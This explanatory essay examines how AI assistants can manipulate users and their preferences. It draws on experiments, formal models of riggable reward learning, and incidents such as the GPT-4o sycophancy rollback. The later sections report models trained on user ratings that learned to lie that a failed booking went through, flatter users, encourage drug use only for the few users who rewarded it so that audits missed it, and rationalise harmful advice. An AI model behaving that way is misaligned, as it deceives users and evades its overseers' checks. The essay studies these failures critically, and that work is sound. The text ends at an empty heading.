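Suppose the guesthouse is missing because the booking service doesn't list it. Nobody intended to hide it, so this isn't manipulation under either Sunstein's definition or the hidden-influence account. The answer is less clear if the guesthouse is missing because the model learned in training to leave out cheap hotels, although no engineer wanted it to.

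Carroll and colleagues discuss four features that a definition for AI systems could use:

- There is an *incentive* if influencing the person increases the reward the system receives in training.
- There is *intent* if we can understand the behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how it serves some objective. This doesn't require a human-like mind.
- *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
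- There is *harm* if, for instance, she would have been better off without the influence.

An incentive to manipulate is weak evidence of manipulation, because a system may have one and never act on it, or do something manipulative by chance without one. Requiring intent would exclude such accidents, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it. One possible test is whether a system adapts to keep its influence. For example, suppose an assistant flatters Ana while suggesting that she book a spa, and she tells it that compliments annoy her. If it replaces the flattery with warnings that the spa is nearly full, it looks as though it is pursuing the booking. If it just stops flattering her, the flattery was probably a habit.

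Carroll and colleagues argue that manipulation probably has to be covert, because influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. This seems too neat, since a father who buys his daughter a phone to end her nagging hasn't accepted her arguments, but he could also have said no. It is also unclear what Ana would need to know for an influence on her not to be covert. If she had to understand how the system works, nearly everything a language model does would be covert.

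To judge whether a suggestion harmed someone, we need something to compare their choice with. If we compare Ana's choice with what she wanted at the start, the explanation about the steps looks harmful just because it changed her mind. If we compare it with what she would have chosen without an assistant, we have to decide whether she would have used a search engine, asked a friend or given up. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but by that definition a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn would be manipulating them.

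Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) defends a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent. In its main hypothetical example, an engineer builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and it learns to show extremist propaganda because people can't look away, even if it disgusts them. This looks like manipulation, although the engineer never intended it. But not everything that bypasses someone's reason manipulates them. If a man who has stopped drinking sees a stranger who resembles his former partner and suddenly wants a drink, the stranger hasn't manipulated him. The proposed difference is that the algorithm shows propaganda partly *because* of its effect on people, whereas the effect on the man doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way.

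The philosopher Michael Klenk says in Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* that an influence can have the function of affecting people without anyone intending it. In his view, a manipulator doesn't care whether their method shows people any reasons to do what the manipulator wants.

Under the definition without intentions, an assistant manipulates Ana if it flatters her because flattery got more bookings in training, but not if it misses the guesthouse because of a gap in a database. The drawback is that Ana's conversation might look the same in either case, so telling them apart requires knowing something about how the model came to behave as it does.

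### Chatbots that sell books

Experiments can more easily measure how far an assistant steers people than whether it manipulates them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 e-book readers choose from a catalogue of about 5,500 books, expecting to receive the one they chose. The researchers randomly designated one in five books as "sponsored". Some participants used a search engine and others talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

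Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
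| chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| chatbot with instructions to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect by itself. The results did not differ significantly from the search engine's, which is reassuring about the order of Ana's hotels. But persuasion had a large effect. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they suited the participants no better than the others did. More than half of the people who chose one after persuasion would probably have chosen a different book with the neutral chatbot.

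The persuasive chatbots rarely made things up. They praised the sponsored books, linked them to what the reader had said, and gave the other books short, flat descriptions or added warnings about them. Playing down the alternatives correlated more strongly with the chatbots' success than praising the sponsored book did, although the researchers didn't vary these tactics separately. A check for false statements would miss most of what the chatbots did. Ana's missing guesthouse is an extreme form of playing down the alternatives.

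Labels and a warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. This is a problem for the hidden-influence account, because telling people which books had sponsors made the influence much less hidden, yet it remained nearly as strong. People may still not have recognised the chatbot's lukewarm remarks about other books as part of the sales pitch. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the advice. The detection score among people shown the labels may also be low because some people don't call it bias when a system openly labels its advertisements.

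Participants could then give up their book for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion had produced genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book costing $7.40 on average, so few of them can have cared much about their choice. After the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, and by just as much in the group that had seen the labels all along.

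The study covers a single session with cheap books, and people may be more careful when booking a holiday. A company could also choose which products to promote to whom, which might make persuasion more effective than it was with books chosen at random.

### Assistants with hidden aims

The largest of these studies had mixed results. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or compared two invented food supplements. They then either talked to the model, which had a covert goal, or read information cards that also favoured one side. In some conversations, the researchers had told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In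 others, they had given it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

On policy and finance, talking to the model changed people's views more than the cards did on most measures. On health, the model without instructions to manipulate was less effective than the cards at strengthening the views people already leaned towards, and neither version of the model significantly affected whether people acted on their choice. Results also varied by country, with India differing most from the other two.

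In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 percent when it wasn't. Yet the two versions were about equally effective in these conversations, which suggests that ordinary one-sided argument accounted for most of the effect. Counting manipulative phrases in a log is therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant influenced someone. A change of mind is also poor evidence of manipulation, because people may have changed their minds for good reasons, so Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure persuasive efficacy and not manipulative efficacy.

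*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without being told which tactics to use.

### Writing assistants with opinions

Assistants can also influence people who only wanted help with their writing. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, who wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested biased ways to continue their sentences. In a survey afterwards, the participants' own views had moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of what it had been doing. The topics included the death penalty and whether people with criminal convictions should vote, according to Science News'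 *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the study's publication in March 2026.

The researchers also warned some people about the bias before or after they wrote. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions moved people's views more than ready-made arguments did. So the effect probably doesn't come only from the information in the suggestions. An opinion may feel more like your own when you write it yourself, even with help.

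Warnings can work in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a version of ChatGPT that was trying to persuade them. It was less persuasive when they had first read that it was biased towards the opposing party. People may find it easier to resist an open argument than an AI's suggested ending to their own sentence, though the warnings in the two studies also differed.

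*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes writers who accepted only suggestions they agreed with but could still lose some control, because an opinionated assistant had chosen which suggestions they saw. Similarly, Ana could honestly approve every hotel on her list without knowing about the guesthouse.

People also often accept AI-written text with little or no editing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and a model turned these into paragraphs. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23 percent of the paragraphs, and mostly very little. The low rate doesn't show whether the paragraphs usually matched their opinions or they accepted approximate versions.

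These changes may not last. An earlier study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), described the shift it caused as probably temporary and no larger than those ordinarily caused by advertising.

### Leading questions and false memories

A leading question can change what people remember as well as what they say they want. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested this with simulated witness interviews. Participants watched a video, then answered misleading questions about it in a survey or from a chatbot playing a police interviewer. One chatbot followed a script, and the other used a language model instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. As the title indicates, talking with the language model increased false memories.

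This matters for elicitation because people often base their wishes on past experience. Suppose the assistant asks Ana whether her parents enjoyed the pool at last year's hotel, which had no pool. If she says "I think so" and the assistant replies that this shows how much they love swimming, she may sincerely report a preference for pools the next time she is asked. The six conversations above don't have this problem, because Ana remembers her parents correctly in all of them.

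### What the law and developers' rules cover

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, also with a threshold of significant harm, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

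None of Ana's six conversations is likely to meet that threshold. Even the missing guesthouse costs her only a few hundred euros. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues counted outcomes that fall short of significant harm, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. The word "purposefully" raises the question of intent again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was adopted, proposed that a systematic pattern of manipulation should be enough, without proof that the system reasons like a human.

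Developers' own rules go further, because they don't require significant harm. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or through selective emphasis. This covers a model that hides the guesthouse to serve an aim it picked up in training. The rule applies less clearly if a travel company tells the assistant to feature certain hotels, since the agenda is then the company's.

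Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models permits evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason. It treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This test would allow the honest suggestion and the explanation about the steps, and rule out the hidden payment. But it works only if the model can recognise its own influence, and a habit of complimenting people before an offer might seem harmless to the model.

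Neither the Act nor the developers' rules clearly cover "four stars". The assistant may have had no agenda when it added the requirement, the requirement does Ana no significant harm, and the assistant would readily tell her about it if she asked.

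## How a system can gain by changing what users want

An assistant can benefit from steering Ana even if nobody has told it to. Suppose its developers train it on how well the finished trip meets her specification. It also helps write that specification, so it can raise its score by finding better hotels or by getting her to ask for something that is easy to find. A user who wants a quiet guesthouse with step-free access is harder to satisfy than one who wants a spa hotel, because such guesthouses are rarer and plenty of spa hotels have rooms free on any weekend.

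Researchers have studied this problem largely in small mathematical models, where they can work out the highest-scoring strategy exactly. They can use these models to prove that a scoring rule rewards influencing users, but not to measure how often real assistants learn to exploit it.

### Which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines systems that learn a goal and pursue it at the same time. Its main example is a child who doesn't know which career to aim for and asks one parent. Whatever that parent says becomes the child's goal. Becoming a banker is easier and earns the child 10 points, while becoming a doctor earns 1.

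Suppose the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". If it wants as many points as possible, it asks the mother. It learns nothing from her answer, but by choosing whom to ask, it has chosen its own goal.

The child would do this even if asking the mother lowered the score by one point, whatever the career. A future banker would then get 9 points instead of 10, and a future doctor would get 0 instead of 1, so asking her is worse for either goal. The child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker are better than 1 as a doctor.

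Whether the child can choose its goal like this depends on what it believes about its parents:

| What the child believes | What its choice of parent does | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | decides the goal | riggable |
| each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | leaves the odds the same, but can change the goal | unriggable but influenceable |
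| the parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | only reveals the goal | uninfluenceable |

Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the world fixes the goal and the system's actions can only help to find out what it is. In symbols,

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) · P(*μ* | *h*)

Here *R* is a goal, *h* is the history of everything the system has done and observed, and the sum runs over all possible worlds *μ*. The history affects the goal only by showing which world the system is in.

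Learning is *unriggable* if the system's behaviour can't change the goal it will end up with on average. For every strategy *π*, the sum

Σ P(*h* | *π*) · *e*(*h*)

must come out the same, where *e*(*h*) is the average of the possible goals after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities. This must hold from every point in the process onwards. If it doesn't, the learning is *riggable*. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable learning never leads a system to pick a strategy that is certain to be worse for every goal, as the child did when it paid to ask its mother. Riggable learning always can, if the goals have the right values.

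Every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. When the parents answer independently, the child has an even chance of becoming a banker whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child's goal then depends on which parent it chooses to ask, so the world alone doesn't fix the goal and the process is influenceable.

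Unriggable learning can still have very bad results. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black and gives it the goal of winning for that side. Before the toss, the system can choose to swap the goals but not the sides, so that if it plays white, its goal is for black to win, and vice versa. Either way, there is a 50 percent chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the system swaps the goals and then loses. The definition doesn't rule this out because it depends only on the average goal, not on which goal goes with which side.

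### Which question to ask

An assistant can choose which question to ask, as the child chooses which parent to ask. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changing only the question can change which option people pick. In an invented example, an assistant earns 10 points for fulfilling a wish for a spa hotel and 1 point for fulfilling a wish for a guesthouse. Of 100 users, 40 want a spa and 40 want a guesthouse, however the assistant asks. The other 20 agree with whatever the question suggests, and split evenly if it suggests nothing.

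| Question | Ask for a spa | Ask for a guesthouse | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wouldn't your parents enjoy some pampering? | 60 | 40 | 6.4 |
| Would they prefer a spa hotel or a guesthouse? | 50 | 50 | 5.5 |
| Wouldn't they enjoy some peace and privacy? | 40 | 60 | 4.6 |

The question about pampering scores best, although four out of five users would give the same answer to any of the three questions. All 100 users get what they asked for. Training that reinforces whatever scores well would favour this question, even if the model never planned to influence anyone.

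The blog post *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes an extreme case. A program guards the secret parts of an online forum. It asks users for a password to check whether they have the right to enter, and it earns rewards for admitting those who do. Armstrong and colleagues note that such a program has an incentive to tell users the password while supposedly asking them for it.

An assistant can also gain by not asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple programs on a version of the career example with a grid of twelve squares, where each move subtracted 0.1 points and the mother's answer counted as the correct goal. When both parents would have said "doctor", the program learned to ask neither of them. Without an answer, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it valued walking straight to the banker's money at 4.9 points. Under the correct goal, doing so was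 worth −0.1. Similarly, Ana's assistant might never ask whether her father can manage stairs if the answer would probably rule out most of the hotels, and checking the log for leading questions wouldn't reveal the omission.

### Answers as evidence

An assistant would have less to gain from a leading question if it treated the answer as evidence of what the user wants and allowed for how it asked. If it took every answer at face value, it could influence its own conclusion through its choice of question. In the earlier pool example, 200 of 1,000 users wanted a pool. Such an assistant would conclude that 670 of them wanted one if it offered everybody a pool, but only 68 if it asked an open question.

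An assistant that used Bayes' rule couldn't do this. Whether it offered everybody a pool or asked the open question, it would estimate that about 200 people wanted one.

But this works only if the assistant knows how often indifferent people say yes, and it usually doesn't. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the 2020 paper, warns that even a system that starts with a prior belief and updates it on evidence can manipulate the learning process. Someone has to specify what facts about the world, such as a user's yes, imply about preferences. If that rule treats a yes as stronger evidence than it is, the assistant again gains by collecting yeses.

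Armstrong and colleagues propose a *counterfactual* remedy, which they illustrate with an envelope. A system with instructions to pursue whatever goal is in the envelope in an hour's time can simply write its own. If it must instead pursue the goal that would have been there if nobody had switched it on, writing one gains it nothing. In general, designers pick a default strategy *π*₀ and define the goal in each world as the one that this strategy would have led to:

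P(*R* | *μ*) = Σ P(*h* | *π*₀, *μ*) · P(*R* | *h*)

Whatever the system then does only helps it find out what the goal is. In the grid version with independent parents, the ordinary program asked the father, who was closer. It expected 5.2 points but earned only 2.45 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual program, whose default was to ask the mother, walked the longer way to her and earned 5.0.

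The drawback is that designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify the learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. For Ana, the default might be the wish list she would have written without an assistant. This would protect her from the question about pampering. But if she realises during the conversation that warm pools would help her father's back, the assistant would have to ignore that too, because she wouldn't have put it on her list.

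### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The counterfactual remedy holds the user's goal fixed, but people's preferences change, sometimes for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) therefore models these changes. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

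The standard model of step-by-step decisions, a *Markov decision process*, consists of a set of situations *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* for how actions change the situation, and a reward function *R* that gives points for each step. A *Dynamic Reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, adds a set Θ of states of mind that the person can be in:

(*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*θ)

A state of mind θ includes anything that affects how the person judges what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function *R*θ, so the same step can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. The rule *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) gives the probability that action *a* leads from situation *s* and state of mind θ to a new situation *s*′ and a new state of mind θ′. The system's actions can therefore change the standard the person uses to judge them.

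In the simplest case, a system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state of mind. The original Bob gives −100 points for being shown conspiracy theories and 10 for being left alone. Once converted, he gives 100 for being shown them and −100 for being left alone.

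Now suppose that Bob's preferences at each step determine the score for that step. This seems reasonable, and it is roughly how recommendation systems that learn from clicks work. The totals are:

| Number of steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the system scores higher by converting Bob, because he objects once and approves from then on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple models in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the person would give higher scores on average after the change than the system could earn without it, the system's best strategy over a long enough period is to cause the change.

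An assistant trained only on single conversations gains nothing by changing what Ana will want next year. If developers trained it on her ratings over many trips, high ratings for later spa trips could make up for a poor rating of the first one, provided that she had become easier to please with spas.

Training on shorter periods isn't a complete solution, because a system can gain from some kinds of influence immediately. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses the user's trust later, and only a system trained on a longer period would take that loss into account. YouTube explored longer periods partly for this reason. But a longer period also gives a system time to discover slower kinds of influence, such as building up an addictive habit.

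### Scoring by what people wanted at the start

If scoring by Bob's current preferences rewards the system for changing them, scoring by the preferences he started with protects the original Bob, but it can also reward the system for keeping him the same. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best strategy is to keep him one. If he then loses interest, the system would do best to convert him back, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to remain one.

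Scoring a system by users' initial preferences can also reward it for changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become a poet. He then finds that he hates the life and gives it −10 points at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

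### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Preferences that determine the score | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| real-time reward | the person's at each step | rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| final reward | the person's at the end | ignores every earlier objection |
| initial reward | the person's at the start | locks preferences in |
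| natural shifts reward | those the person would have developed without the system | can't help people improve on them, and still turns Derek into a poet |
| constrained real-time reward | the person's at each step, but the system must not change how they develop | often allows little beyond doing nothing |
| myopic reward | the person's at the current step, ignoring the future | rewards clickbait and limits what the system can do |
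| privileged reward | one set that the designers consider correct | somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | every set the person could come to have | often allows only doing nothing |

A rating that Ana gives after the weekend is closest to the final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models, on people's choices between finished answers, is also closest to the final reward.

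ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. A strategy is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among those strategies, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one set of preferences without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every possible Bob would welcome. But the original Bob objects to every conspiracy theory, so the system can only leave him alone.

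Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They support this with a handful of tiny examples built to show where each objective fails. These examples are enough to refute a claim that one of the objectives is always safe, but they don't show that the objectives fail often. For instance, scoring by current preferences goes wrong with Bob but leaves Derek alone. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences will develop. This makes the result stronger in one respect, because better knowledge of users wouldn't remove the problem.

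A defender of real-time scoring could reply that if the scores are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add scores over time and compare the original Bob's scores with the converted Bob's, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. The defender could also argue that if Bob minds the change so much, he should score the first conspiracy theory far below −100 to account for all the years that will follow. But then the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's forever.

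### The same numbers for Diana

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave this example the same numbers as Bob's, with −100 for the first nudge and 100 for each later one.

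Many people would approve of the nudge and object to converting Bob. But a rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a problem may not show which influence is legitimate.

They accept that the two cases look identical partly because their description leaves out things that matter, such as whether the influence works through false claims, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. The same difficulty arises in Ana's case, since an accurate remark about warm pools and a run of compliments could both take her from no view on spas to wanting one. A model that records only what she wanted before and after can't distinguish the two, so it would also need to represent how the assistant changed her mind.

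### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on DR-MDPs and find ParetoUD too cautious. They write that doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD. This isn't quite right, because ParetoUD rejects inaction whenever another strategy is better for one set of preferences and worse for none. But they are right that inaction may often be the only strategy it allows when people have conflicting preferences.

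They propose to let a system influence people within limits. One limit compares the person's preferences under the system's strategy *π* with those under a baseline *π*₀:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θ*t* | *π*], E[θ*t* | *π*₀])

Here E[θ*t*] is the person's expected preferences at time *t*, and *d* measures the distance between the two. Each Δ(*t*) has a maximum, and their sum must stay within a budget. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, for a teaching assistant, a human tutor. For Ana, it might be a good travel agent.

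This formula has the same weakness as unriggability, because it compares averages. If an assistant pushed Ana hard towards a spa in half of their conversations and equally hard away from one in the other half, the average could match the baseline even though every conversation had changed her preference a lot. A limit on the amount of influence also treats the remark about warm pools and the compliments alike if they change her preferences equally.

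Another of their constraints does address how preferences form, requiring that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. This constraint would count against showing Ana a list of hotels that she wrongly takes to be complete. Others concern conflict between a person's short-term wants and long-term values, whether she later endorses what happened, and whether her options stay open when her preferences are uncertain. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences and how large the budget should be, and say that these choices depend partly on values. They also acknowledge that a baseline of not intervening is unsuitable where existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction.

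The same question of which changes to respect arises in real data. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examined people's moral judgements about who should receive a kidney and found signs that these judgements changed over time in several ways. It suggests that a system should adapt to legitimate changes, for example by reweighting people's answers, and use noise-tolerant methods when answers merely fluctuate. Developers still have to decide whether a given change is legitimate or just noise.

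Users can try to influence the system in return. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose impulses conflict with her real interests and who can act strategically, for instance by skipping a tempting video so that the algorithm will show her fewer like it. She succeeds only if she plans far enough ahead. Otherwise, the algorithm in effect aligns her with its own objective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators did answer strategically, overriding their own judgement when they believed that their answers would shape a system. But Ana is planning only one weekend, so she has little reason to train her assistant for future ones.

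*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a whole population, in which people differ, influence each other and face changing conditions. An assistant that locks in one person's preferences may do little harm, but millions of assistants doing so could slow changes in a society's values.

A system can also raise its score without changing what users want, by getting them to rate it more highly than it deserves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which reports training experiments, calls this *feedback gaming* and distinguishes it from deeper and more lasting changes to users' preferences or values. An assistant could get a top rating from Ana by making her want a spa, or by telling her the spa is quiet when it is next to a main road.

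## User satisfaction as evidence

Suppose Ana reads the finished plan for her parents' weekend and clicks the thumbs-up. Developers use clicks like this as *satisfaction signals*, meaning evidence that users got what they wanted. They use star ratings, accepted drafts and return visits in the same way. Ana's click has at least four possible explanations:

- The plan met her request. She wanted a quiet place for under 600 euros, and the assistant found one.
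- The answer was pleasant. The assistant called her a thoughtful daughter, and she would have liked an equally charming plan for a worse hotel.
- Her wants moved to fit the answer. She began with a guesthouse in mind, came to want a spa during the conversation, and judged the plan by her new standard.
- She wanted to hand over the decision. She was tired of comparing hotels and would have approved of any reasonable choice.

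Several of these can be true at once. Asking Ana why she clicked may not show which are true, since Wu's annotators readily gave reasons for preferring answers they had rejected.

Collecting more ratings doesn't help either. In an invented example, two assistants each serve 100 users and receive 80 thumbs-ups:

| Main reason for the thumbs-up | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| request met | 60 | 25 |
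| pleasant answer | 10 | 25 |
| wants moved | 5 | 20 |
| decision handed over | 5 | 10 |
| total | 80 | 80 |

The developer sees only the bottom row. If a change makes assistant A more charming, and it gains 15 thumbs-ups for pleasantness but loses 10 from people whose requests it no longer meets, its approval rises from 80 to 85 percent. A developer who compares the two versions by their ratings will then release the one that meets fewer requests.

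### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Training on ratings rewards whatever raises them, including changes to what users want. In 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* tested what a language model learns under this pressure. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these verdicts, let it talk to the simulated users again, and repeated the cycle. There were four kinds of conversation:

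| The user | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | hiding the failure | to lie that the booking had gone through, or talk the user out of the trip |
| is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | encouragement | to encourage it |
| is unsure whether to try something harmful | getting the user to try it, because the simulated user then enjoyed it | to leave out the risks |
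| asks about politics | agreement | to agree with even extreme views |

The booking conversations are the closest to Ana's. The user couldn't see that the tool had failed, so she gave an immediate thumbs-up when the model lied about it. The model could also ask whether she really wanted to visit New York in this weather. If a user then drops the trip and thanks the assistant for its advice, she has changed what she wants, but her rating looks the same as one for a successful booking.

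Most people probably would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2 percent of users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions. It encouraged drug use only with them and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Anyone checking a random sample of its conversations would probably have thought it harmless.

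One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. In the conversations about drugs, theft and violence, the harmful behaviour hardly fell even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. The model scored better on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so it looked safer than it was. Those tests were also poor at detecting the problem. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2 percent of users showed no difference.

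The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This worked somewhat better, but because the filter caught lies about successful bookings, the model learned to discourage users from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In conversations about politics and about drugs, theft and violence, the model could still become harmful by learning from borderline replies that the filter let through.

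The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so asking a model about its motives may not reveal much.

The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made these users reward bad behaviour. They concede that one of their set-ups, in which users enjoy the harmful thing they try, is unrealistic. The results show that training can find and exploit such users if they exist, but the experiments did not measure how many real users are like this. The models were also small by today's standards, although the same behaviour appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters.

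### Hearts and thumbs from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to collect more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. About one message in a thousand got a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a preference model to predict hearts and used it alongside separate models for helpfulness and safety.

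In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the version trained without them. It scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and its tone was more positive and bubbly. Users often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, and too much training on hearts led the model to sign off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The preference model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users rarely send a heart after a refusal.

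Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the preference model's scores correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts that real users gave. But Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts mainly capture positive tone, and they recommend separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

OpenAI had a more public failure with its own ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users even when this didn't serve them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

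Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals that guided training. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together, not the clicks alone, had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Ratings then misled OpenAI a second time. Before the release, it gave the new version to a few users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a release even when the ratings look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

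User feedback still had some use. It was among the signals OpenAI was watching in the days after the release, when the company realised something was wrong. OpenAI also points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, but the assistant may not be at fault. The simulated travellers, for example, gave bad ratings to a model that honestly told them their booking had failed.

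### Approval and regret on Claude.ai

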